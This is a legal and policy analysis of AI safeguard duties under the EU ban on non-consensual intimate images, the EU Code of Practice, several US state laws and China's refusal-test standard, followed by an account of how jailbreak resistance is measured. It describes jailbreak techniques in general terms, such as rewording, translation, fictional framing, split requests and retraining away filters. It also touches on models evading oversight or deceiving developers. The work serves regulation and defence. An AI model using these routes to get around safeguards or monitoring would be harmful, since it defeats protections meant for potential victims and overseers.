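If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 tries is 98%. The outcome should therefore count as reproducible, even though any single attempt will probably fail. An inspector who tried the request only ten times would have an 82% chance of seeing only refusals. The calculation helps explain why Recital 12 lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards. If the service locks an account after five blocked requests, the user's chance falls to about 10%, though he may open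 another account.

A tester who gets past these safeguards may produce illegal material. For intimate images, testers can avoid this problem by using a volunteer who consents. For child sexual abuse material, Recital 13 mentions red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) as a legitimate use, but only where national law provides a defence.

### What counts as a significant modification

In Article 5, the phrase "significant technical modification" helps determine which systems the ban covers, because the ban excludes systems that users must modify significantly to obtain the material. In Recital 12, the same phrase helps determine which attacks the safeguards must withstand, because safeguards are adequate only if they account for "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

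The recital therefore narrows the duty. The article requires safeguards that take account of all foreseeable misuse, with no exception for users who modify the system. Suppose an image generator produces nude pictures of real people on a plain request, so the ban clearly covers it. Under the article alone, its provider would also have to consider users who retrain it, but under the recital it would not. A court would probably follow the recital, because it explains an open term in the article without contradicting the article.

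Neither text defines "significant". One could measure it by the user's effort or by how much the system changes, and the two can give opposite results. Someone who spends two days collecting photographs and retraining a model has made a significant modification by either measure. But users can download a small add-on file that someone else has trained and load it with a few clicks, which changes the system a great deal.

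Effort is the better measure of what is significant. Recital 11 justifies the ban partly on the ground that these systems "enable abuse at scale", and abuse reaches that scale when it is easy. Rewording a request, translating it or changing a setting should never count as significant, and neither should deleting the one line of code that switches on a filter, although that is technical. Ready-made add-ons are the hard case because, on this view, the add-on's maker did the significant work and the user did not, yet the provider of the original system had no part in making it.

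### A hosted service and a downloadable model

Suppose a company's own servers run an image generator built on a model with systemic risk, and a user gets the generator to undress a colleague in a photograph. Another company publishes a similar model's weights, and a user retrains the model at home for the same purpose. The table compares what the two texts require, assuming both companies have signed the Code's safety and security chapter.

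| | Code of Practice, Commitment 5 | Ban in Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Systemic risks, which may or may not include intimate images | Non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material |
| Hosted service, reworded request | Safeguards must withstand it as far as the signatory's own risk criteria require | Safeguards must withstand it if it is foreseeable |
| Downloadable model, user deletes a filter | Signatory must allow for it | Provider probably must allow for it |
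| Downloadable model, user retrains it | Signatory must allow for it | Probably outside the ban, as a significant modification |
| New way round the safeguards | Signatory reassesses the risk and restricts or withdraws the model if necessary | Provider corrects it, as far as is reasonable for that kind of release |

The Code may add nothing on intimate images. It lists them, along with child sexual abuse material, among the examples that signatories must consider when they identify risks, but not among the four compulsory systemic risks. A systemic risk must also be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. A signatory could argue that the risk is not systemic because much smaller models already produce such images. That argument is weaker for a service with millions of users, because under the Code a model's reach can also increase a risk. The ban makes this question less important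 for intimate images.

The provider of the hosted service can plainly foresee that users will reword their requests, particularly after the Grok affair. A filter that reads only the request will miss new phrasings, so the provider should also have one that examines the finished picture. Terms of use alone are not enough. The Irish law firm William Fry notes in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that the recitals list usage restrictions as only one of several measures, and concludes that a provider with nothing but contract terms would find it difficult to show that its measures are adequate.

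If the service has both filters, they match the state of the art, and a user still finds a previously unknown way around them, the provider is probably not in breach. If the user posts the method on a forum and others repeat it, the outcome becomes known and reproducible, and the provider must correct it. The provider controls the servers and can change the filter for every user at once, so it would have little excuse for a long delay, although the regulation sets no deadline.

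Some hosted services let customers retrain a model through the provider's own interface. Such retraining should not count as a significant modification by the user, however much it changes the model, because the provider offers it as one of the system's functions and can inspect the customer's training images.

Timing matters more for the downloadable model, because once people have copies, the provider can't update them, monitor their use or recall them. Measure 4.2 of the Code lists withdrawal and recall among a signatory's options, but neither does much about copies on private computers, so the decision has to come before publication. Measure 5.1 therefore requires signatories to take their "release and distribution strategy" into account, and it gives keeping the weights private at first as an example of a safeguard. If cheap retraining removes the safeguards and the model is dangerous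 without them, a signatory that applies the Code honestly cannot publish the weights.

Commitment 5 continues to apply after publication, whereas the security duties in Commitment 6 end. The signatory must keep monitoring for misuse, for example on software repositories and public forums.

Under the ban, a provider who publishes weights has a lighter duty, which covers what its system does as released and simple workarounds. A filter in a separate program is a poor safeguard because users can delete it. Removing sexual images from the training data is better, because a user cannot restore what the model never learned without supplying new material. A user who retrains the model with such material takes on most of the responsibility. If he then offers it to others as an undressing app, he becomes a provider whose system has a prohibited purpose, and no safeguard can excuse him. If he keeps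 it for private use, only other law applies, such as national criminal law.

A provider who publishes only a model's weights might argue that the ban does not apply, since it covers AI systems. Under Recital 97 of the original Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. However, Recital 12 of the 2026 regulation expressly mentions open-source releases. The argument is also harder to sustain when developers publish weights together with software that runs them, as most do, but it might succeed for a bare file of weights.

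Recital 12 also limits the duty to correct misuse to what is reasonable for the release method. For published weights, this might mean fixing the next version, warning users and asking sites that host a retrained copy to remove it. Distributors of apps built on such copies can be easier to reach than the developers. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

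### Should the duty depend on what a provider could foresee?

The European Parliament and Council defend the test as proportionate. In Recital 14 they accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They call the ban "closely tailored", partly because providers of systems with other purposes owe only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Nolte and colleagues' point about Article 15 supports them. If nobody can anticipate every attack, a duty to withstand every attack would forbid general image generators. Under Recital 12, the ban should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images.

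In a statement that the Romanian news site Ziare.com printed in *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called it far from sufficient to remove non-consensual nudified images after the harm is done, or to label them. Her argument weighs against a duty that begins only with the first complaint and supports a foreseeability test, which requires precautions before there is a victim. It would also support a stricter rule, and Virkkunen did not address how a provider should treat attacks that nobody expected.

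The main argument against the test is that attackers adapt, as Nolte and colleagues also observe. A provider can meet the standard while a new technique works on its system, and the first victims of that technique have no claim that the provider broke the ban. The duty to correct misuse protects only later victims. The Code's drafters responded to this problem by requiring a safety margin, and they also recognised the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The ban has no equivalent, so a provider can comply with safeguards that only just hold against known techniques.

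Foreseeability is also a poor guide to liability when the attack is entirely predictable. Anyone who publishes the weights of an image model can foresee that someone will retrain it to generate fake nude images of people. The ban probably excludes this case, and the reason must be the size of the modification, since the retraining is foreseeable. The exclusion keeps open publication possible and puts the blame on the person who did the retraining, but it also means that nobody earlier in the supply chain has a duty under the ban to make such retraining harder.

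How much the foreseeability test demands of a provider will depend on how generally one describes the attack. It is always foreseeable that users will reword a refused request, so on that description nearly every jailbreak is foreseeable and the provider's defence depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable and adequate. Describing the attack by its exact wording, which is almost never foreseeable, would make the provider answerable only for tricks that someone has already published. That is too narrow, because Recital 12 refers to "known and reasonably foreseeable" misuse, and foreseeable misuse must therefore include more than the known tricks. An intermediate approach is to describe the attack by its technique, so that a provider should expect euphemisms, translations, fictional settings and requests split into harmless-looking steps, whatever words the user chooses.

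Hindsight makes this harder, because an attack tends to look obvious once explained. A provider can protect itself by keeping a dated list of the techniques it considered and tested before release. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by giving examples in its draft guidelines on the ban, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

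## 2024 to 2026: American state laws and China's numerical thresholds

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers of very large AI models to protect them against theft and misuse, but the governor vetoed it. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. Texas's law focuses on developers' intent. A Chinese standard sets minimum scores that a model should reach in testing.

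### The duty to protect that California vetoed

Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a very large model before starting to train it. A summary in the National Law Review describes the duty as "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modifications after training. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" and other sophisticated actors. The clause covered theft, jailbreaking and retraining that removes safeguards. The European Code of Practice divides these between two commitments.

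A version of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* bill defines an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with "sophisticated levels of expertise and significant resources" that combines hacking, physical intrusion and deception to establish itself inside an organisation's systems. Security specialists mostly use the term for groups that work for states. The bill would therefore have required developers to consider these attackers, which the Code of Practice never mentions.

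*A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors* called this passage the bill's "single biggest flaw". But the bill required reasonable protections, which is a duty of care. A developer robbed by an intelligence service could have defended itself by showing that it had taken the measures a careful company would take against such a thief. It could not have argued that it had no duty to guard against spies. The worry is still understandable, given RAND's conclusion about how long protection against the most capable states would take.

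The bill also required reasonable care in building safeguards against critical harms, and third-party audits from 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reports that he highlighted concerns about which models it covered, so the veto is weak evidence that he objected to the security duty. However, the law he signed a year later left that duty out.

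### Three laws with nearly the same wording

California's governor announced the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that repealed and replaced the original text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

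All three laws cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. The security provisions apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. A company with $100 million in revenue could train an equally powerful model and, under these laws, would not have to report how it protects the weights. Article 55 of the EU AI Act has no revenue exemption.

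California requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risks. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The same phrase appears in the texts from the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

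| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the developer must publish on security | How it "approaches" the subject | "In detail", how it "handles" the subject | How it "approaches" the subject |
| Attackers named | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
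| Theft of weights reportable | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Time limit for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not in SB 53 | None | Every year from 2028 |

None of these laws sets a level of security. New York's requirement to describe protections "in detail" calls for a fuller document, but a detailed description of weak protection would still satisfy it. The Illinois framework duty begins in 2028, and the framework has to describe the developer's practices, whatever they are. Nee described the Illinois law as requiring safeguards against theft and tampering from January 2027, but in that month large developers only have to begin filing a disclosure statement that mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

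The laws also require each developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the state enforces a standard that the company wrote itself. In New York, a large developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded the final text, sets the same maximums.

Suppose one developer promises to keep every copy of its model weights on confidential-computing hardware, but an inspector finds a copy on a backup server without it. Another developer promises only passwords and access logs, and has both. Only the first developer has broken the law, even though its security is better. A cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less next year, which the law allows if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

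There are some limits on how little a company can promise. Its framework must address every topic on the list, including how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Customers and journalists can also compare published frameworks. But a company may redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets, so outsiders are likely to learn least about security.

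### Which attackers a framework must address

The phrase "internal or external parties" covers everyone, clearly including insiders, which improves on "third parties" in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. But unlike the Code of Practice, it does not specify an attacker's skill, money or time. A developer could therefore address the topic by describing defences that would stop only an amateur.

An "unauthorized" transfer does not have to be malicious, so the framework must cover accidental leaks as well as theft. The wording fits a model that copies its own weights less well, because it is odd to call a model a "party". The New York and Illinois lists help cover this case, because developers must also explain how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" when they use it internally.

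Jailbreaks do not appear on the lists. They matter only if they could lead to a catastrophic risk, for which a developer must describe its mitigations. The New York and Illinois definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

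- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This definition could cover a user who jailbreaks a model to learn how to make a nerve agent. It probably would not cover a criminal who jailbreaks one to attack a hospital network and directs each step himself, because a human is supervising the cyberattack. The legislators seem to have had autonomous models in mind. A framework can therefore omit human-directed cyberattacks, a familiar kind of misuse, however great the damage, although SB 1047's security clause expressly covered misuse.

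### When a developer must report a theft

In New York and Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's definition has the same limit.

If criminals copy a model's weights in March and somebody uses the copy in September to make a poison that injures one person, the developer does not have to report the theft in March, even if it knows exactly what was taken. Its time limit begins only when it learns enough to reasonably believe that the theft led to the injury. It may never learn that, because whoever has the copy can run it on private computers. Signatories of the Code of Practice, by contrast, must report the theft itself within days.

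New York and Illinois require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt, so the rule can protect only later victims.

Legislators had some reason to set a high threshold, since an agency that is told about every suspicious login will miss the important reports. That argument does not apply to the theft of a complete set of weights, which should be rare and is hard to undo. The same definition sets a lower threshold for deception by a model than for theft of its weights. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the developer must report it once the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been injured.

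The time limits for reporting incidents differ more than the definitions. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) contrasts the 72 hours allowed in Illinois and New York with California's 15 days. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred or from when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. The better reading is that the earlier moment counts, since a developer could otherwise postpone the report by postponing its conclusion. A developer might still argue that it can wait for its own determination.

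New York could close some of these gaps without a new law. The office within the state's Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could use that power to ask for reports of thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, although a developer might object that this rewrites the statute's definition.

### Who checks

The Attorney General enforces the law in each of the three states. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, while California's does not and lets covered employees sue over retaliation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that New York's final text omitted the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. These omissions make breaches harder to find, because outsiders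 can read a company's framework but cannot see whether the company follows it.

New York also lets a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from an incident. If a thief steals the developer's model, this argument does not protect the developer from the law's own penalties, which are for missing documents, false statements, late reports and broken promises, not for the harm the thief causes. The provision is more likely to matter when a victim sues under other law.

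Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, a developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

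An auditor can thus discover that a company never installed the hardware it promised. That is an improvement on California and New York, where the Attorney General might learn of it only from a leak. But the audit measures compliance with the law, so if a company's security is weak but matches its weak framework, the auditor has to report compliance. The auditor must have experience of working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but the law does not mention expertise in computer security. The law also gives the auditor access to "materials", which may not include permission to test the company's servers by attacking them. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and can choose a more lenient one the next year.

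California adopted rules for AI auditors in September 2026, but SB 53, as signed in 2025, does not require developers to hire one. The law lets the state accept compliance with equivalent or stricter federal rules instead of its own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York can do something similar for incident reports. Illinois can do so for its whole law, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

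### Texas: intent, and misuse by others

Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which the governor signed in June, has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, with no special rules for large models. It prohibits developing or deploying a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to incite suicide, violence or crime, and developing or distributing one with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

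Suppose a company offers an image generator with no filters, and customers use it to make fake nude images of their classmates. The company is probably in breach of the EU's ban, because this misuse is foreseeable and it has no safeguards. In Texas, the company can argue that the generator also draws landscapes, so producing such images was not its sole intent. Indifference to misuse does not violate the Texas rule, and the state's law contains no general duty to resist attack.

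The enforcement rules in the Texas Legislature's codified chapter, *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), also protect developers. Under section 552.105(e), a court may not find a defendant liable if "another person uses the artificial intelligence system" in a prohibited manner. Taken literally, this provision would clear a developer that built a system for an illegal purpose if a customer used it for that same purpose. A more sensible reading would limit the defence to liability for what the customer did.

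A defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback or through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The purpose is sound, since a company that fears its own test results will test less. But the provision fits awkwardly with prohibitions based on intent, because a company that intended a violation would rarely need testing to discover it. It may be useful where a few employees acted without management's knowledge. The provision does not require the company to fix what the testing finds. A separate rule gives every alleged violator 60 days to cure the violation before the Attorney General may sue, so a company that tests and makes repairs can benefit from both protections.

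The provision also protects a defendant that finds the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Compliance alone is not a defence. Texas also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required" unless the state shows otherwise, although none of the chapter's prohibitions mentions reasonable care. The Attorney General can demand a description of the system's user safeguards and known limitations, but only after receiving a complaint.

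### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, models and safety measures, according to the contents page of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025). ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the standard largely repeats TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document, but has a higher status. An appendix to the standard lists 31 security risks in five categories.

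The test for refusals works with two sets of questions. The compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions gives these figures, which are second-hand:

- The refusal bank has at least 500 questions that a model should decline to answer. Testers put 300 of them to the model, and it must refuse at least 95%.
- The non-refusal bank has at least 500 legitimate questions. Testers again use 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

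The non-refusal bank is a good idea, because a model that refused everything would pass the refusal test. The European and American texts have no comparable limit on over-cautious safeguards. A fixed pass mark is also much easier to check than a framework, because an official who counts 280 refusals out of 300 knows the model has failed without judging whether its maker's approach was "appropriate" or "adequate".

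The result says much less about a determined user. To pass, a model must refuse 285 of the 300 questions, which leaves 15 answers. One possibility is that the model decides partly at random and refuses any of these questions 95% of the time. A user who asks the same question 20 times, with nobody intervening, then gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If a model has an independent 5% chance of answering a question it should refuse each time it is asked, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting an answer. A model that always refuses the same 285 test questions and always answers the other 15 could get the same score. Repeating a refused question would not work on this second model, but anyone who asked one of the 15 would get an answer at once. Both models could therefore meet the pass mark while needing different defences. Limiting repeated attempts would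 help with the first, but the second would need its 15 weak points fixed.

Both calculations also assume that the user asks questions like those in the bank. A jailbreaker rewrites the question until it gets past the safeguards. If each rewritten version has a 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, even though the model could have passed the test by refusing 95% of the bank's questions. The 95% is an average over the bank, and it can overstate how reliably the model refuses, since a provider that knows the 500 questions can train its model to refuse those and little else.

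The threshold also has limited legal force. ChinaTalk describes GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard that is not legally binding, and the standard's assessment methods are in an appendix that the contents page marks as informative. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, regulators still refer to such standards when they enforce the binding rules, so a provider may be unwise to fall short of them. The editors' commentary in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an English translation of the standard, calls it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models.

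## 2025 to 2026: what tests of resistance to attack can prove

A score on known questions, like the one in China's standard, is easy to check but is weak evidence of how a system handles a user who rewrites the questions. European providers have no fixed pass mark. The provider of a high-risk system must keep documentation that demonstrates compliance, and a signatory of the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office how it tested its safeguards, but both largely choose the evidence themselves. They can offer scores on a fixed set of attacks, results of attacks by testers who adapt to the defence, bug bounties, red-team exercises with a stated budget, or mathematical certification.

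### Scores on a fixed set of attacks

The provider of a CV-screening tool might collect 1,000 CVs that contain hidden instructions, run them through the tool and report that 980 of them left the ranking unchanged. This test takes little effort, and anyone with the same files can repeat it. The provider can also run it after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. But the score only supports a claim about those 1,000 files, because the attacks were written before the defence and a provider who knows the files can tune the tool to them.

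Research on image classifiers suggests how much such scores can overstate resistance. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers with built-in defences against attack. Using a standard combination of four attacks, they measured lower resistance than first reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. One cause of inflated scores is gradient masking. Many attacks calculate which small change to an image will push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defences disrupt this calculation without removing the mistakes, so these attacks fail while another kind succeeds.

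A strong fixed set of attacks is still a good first test, because failing it proves a weakness. Passing it rules out only the weaknesses that those attacks can expose.

An average score across several kinds of attack can also overstate how well a classifier resists attack. Talluri tested leading classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats. The tests included slight changes to every pixel, larger changes to a few pixels, and shifts of the whole image. Average resistance across the kinds of change was 23.5 percentage points higher than resistance to the worst kind. Suppose a classifier withstands three kinds of change on 60% of images and a fourth on only 20%. Its provider could truthfully report an average of 50%, but an attacker who used the fourth kind would succeed on 80% of images.

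The 23.5-point figure needs some caution, because it comes from a single-author preprint that evaluates the author's own testing tool, and testing on CIFAR-10 is very different from testing a cancer-detection system. But other researchers found the same pattern. In a benchmark that Talluri cites, Dai and colleagues exposed 16 classifiers to nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Under the worst attack, the classifiers did worse than random guessing.

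### What 1,000 failed attacks prove

Now suppose that all 1,000 manipulated CVs fail to move the ranking. The provider can't conclude that the success rate is zero, but it can calculate an upper limit. Let p be the probability that one attack of this kind succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

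(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. If one of the 1,000 attacks had succeeded, the limit would rise to about 0.47%.

In many uses, an accident rate of 0.3% would be excellent, but an attacker whose attempts each had a 0.3% chance of success would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 231 independent attempts.

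The limit also holds only if the attempts are independent, and in test sets they often are not. The 1,000 CVs might contain ten techniques in 100 wordings each. If all the wordings of one technique tend to succeed or fail together, the provider has closer to ten independent results than 1,000. The limit for ten results is 26%.

The most important restriction is that the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, in the same proportions. Suppose one technique always works but makes up only 1 in 2,000 of the attacks the testers sample from. The chance that 1,000 draws miss it is 0.9995^1,000, or about 61%. The testers would then report a limit of 0.3%, which is correct because the true average rate, 0.05%, is below it. But an attacker who knows the technique would use it every time and always succeed.

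A test cannot include techniques that nobody has invented yet. Ten million failed attempts with last year's techniques would lower the limit on their success rate to 0.00003%, but a new technique could still work every time. An honest entry in a compliance file would therefore be narrow: "With 95% confidence, no more than 0.3% of attacks from these 20 techniques, in the proportions tested, would succeed against the version of 1 March."

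The version matters because providers change their systems and sell them in several forms. *GPT-5.5* (2026), the system card in which OpenAI describes its tests of that model, reports results from offline evaluations unless it notes otherwise. OpenAI generally treats these results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more parallel computing, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the difference could matter. This is a reasonable way to limit testing, but it makes the evidence for Pro partly an inference, and a regulator should ask for the reasons behind that inference.

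### Testers who adapt to the defence

A tester who studies each response before choosing the next attempt comes closer to a real attacker, and the difference in results can be large. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues in which giving an automated attack on language models a better objective raised its success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%. A test using only the older objective would have made the defence look strong.

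The 3/n rule does not apply to an adaptive tester's attempts, because each one depends on the last. The same reasoning can apply to whole teams. Suppose five independent teams of similar skill each spend 40 hours attacking a system and fail. With 95% confidence, at most 45% of similar teams would succeed in 40 hours. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 teams, which few providers could afford. Adaptive testing therefore seldom supports a precise probability, but it can show that particular people, with particular access, did not succeed in a given time.

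A red-team exercise should state the testers' number, skill, hours, money and starting access, so that an official can compare these resources with those of the threat actor the provider is supposed to resist. If the testers succeed, the exercise proves that the system has a weakness and shows roughly what resources are needed to find it. If they fail, it proves only that a successful attack would probably take more resources than they had.

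In a bug bounty, the provider pays outsiders for each weakness they report. This brings in people with many different ideas and can continue for as long as the system is on sale, so it can help find attacks that nobody foresaw. If nobody reports a weakness, the system may be strong, or hardly anyone may have tried because the reward was, say, EUR 500. Someone who finds a serious weakness may also earn more by selling it to criminals. A bounty therefore counts as evidence only if it comes with figures on participation, hours and rewards, a description of its scope, and the time the provider took to fix each weakness. A high number of reports is not a bad sign in itself, and a regulator that treated it as one would encourage providers to offer small rewards.

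Public competitions let researchers compare many models under the same attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with the company Gray Swan AI, did this with data from its Agent Security Challenge. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). A provider therefore can't use a model's general ability as evidence that it resists attack. The attack success rates come from a selection of the competition's attacks, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting how often an ordinary customer's attacks would succeed.

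### How long experts need to defeat a safeguard

AISI also tests safeguards directly by having its experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests to the same model. By the time of the report, AISI had found one for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

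The time this took varied greatly. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, compares it across types of request. Two press accounts cover AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5: The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| What AISI tested | Harmful requests | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | Reported by |
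|---|---|---|---|
| An unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness | AISI |
| An unnamed system released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours, with a new jailbreak | AISI |
| Frontier models, by type of request | Biological misuse | 5 hours | Davies |
| Frontier models, by type of request | Other harmful content | 10 minutes | Davies |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | The Decoder |

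These figures are more informative than a statement that every safeguard failed. A regulator that asked only whether experts could break a system would get the same answer for both unnamed systems, although the later one took about 40 times as much effort to break. AISI attributes such differences mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying their defences. That finding supports a duty to take appropriate measures, because providers evidently can do better if they try. The test results also count against a literal duty to withstand every attack, since no tested system would have met it.

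Time to defeat is an imprecise measure when it is taken only once, as most of the results above were, because another team might have been faster or slower. In the simplest model, every hour of work brings the same chance of success. Under that model, a single measured time of seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 136 hours (a 90% confidence interval). Measurements from several independent teams would narrow that range.

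The time it takes to find a jailbreak also doesn't show how long later attackers will need to use it. An expert may need seven hours to find a new one, but once somebody publishes it, others may need only minutes, as with the publicly known weakness in the table. A provider should therefore report how quickly it finds and blocks published jailbreaks, as well as how long experts needed to find new ones. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts to develop a similar attack. It also warns that getting a model to answer may not indicate the actual risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

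Seven hours of expert work to defeat the safeguards would cost EUR 1,400 at an assumed rate of EUR 200 an hour. The Code of Practice expects signatories to protect their weights against thieves with budgets of up to EUR 1 million. The comparison is imperfect because the experts' training cost much more than the seven hours and a thief gains far more than a jailbreaker. But a company that defends its weights against months of professional attack may have safeguards that one professional can defeat in a day.

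A single overall figure can also hide weaknesses. Safeguards designed for biological misuse may not block other harmful requests, and AISI saw some harmful requests succeed without any jailbreak. According to Davies, models with downloadable weights, whose safeguards users can remove, are 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

A test result can also go out of date almost immediately. According to Digital Watch, the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including those in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version it received was misconfigured. The six-hour result therefore applies to a system that OpenAI had already changed, and nobody outside the company had confirmed that the changes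 worked. A compliance file that lists a weakness and its repair should include a test done after the repair, preferably by the testers who found the weakness.

### Mathematical certification

Certification gives a worst-case guarantee for a given image. It covers every attack within a defined range, even those nobody has tried. A common range allows each colour value of a pixel (0 to 255) to change by up to 8. Some methods calculate the proof from the structure of the model. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that small changes to the image cannot overturn it. Because the margin is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

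Certification gives a guarantee for individual images, not for the whole system. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 images and obtains a certificate for 600. For those 600, the provider has a worst-case guarantee that no attack within the range can work. For new images, it has only an average-case estimate that about 60% will qualify, give or take three percentage points, and that estimate holds only if they resemble the test images. The provider can extend the guarantee to new images that earn a certificate by checking each one while the system is in use and sending the rest to a person.

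The range is the main limit. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by much more than 8, and one who rotates the image slightly changes nearly all of them. Text is harder still because it has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) mentions research that measures how well a text classifier's answer holds up when words are replaced. Resistance to replaced words would not protect a CV-screening tool from an applicant who adds a sentence.

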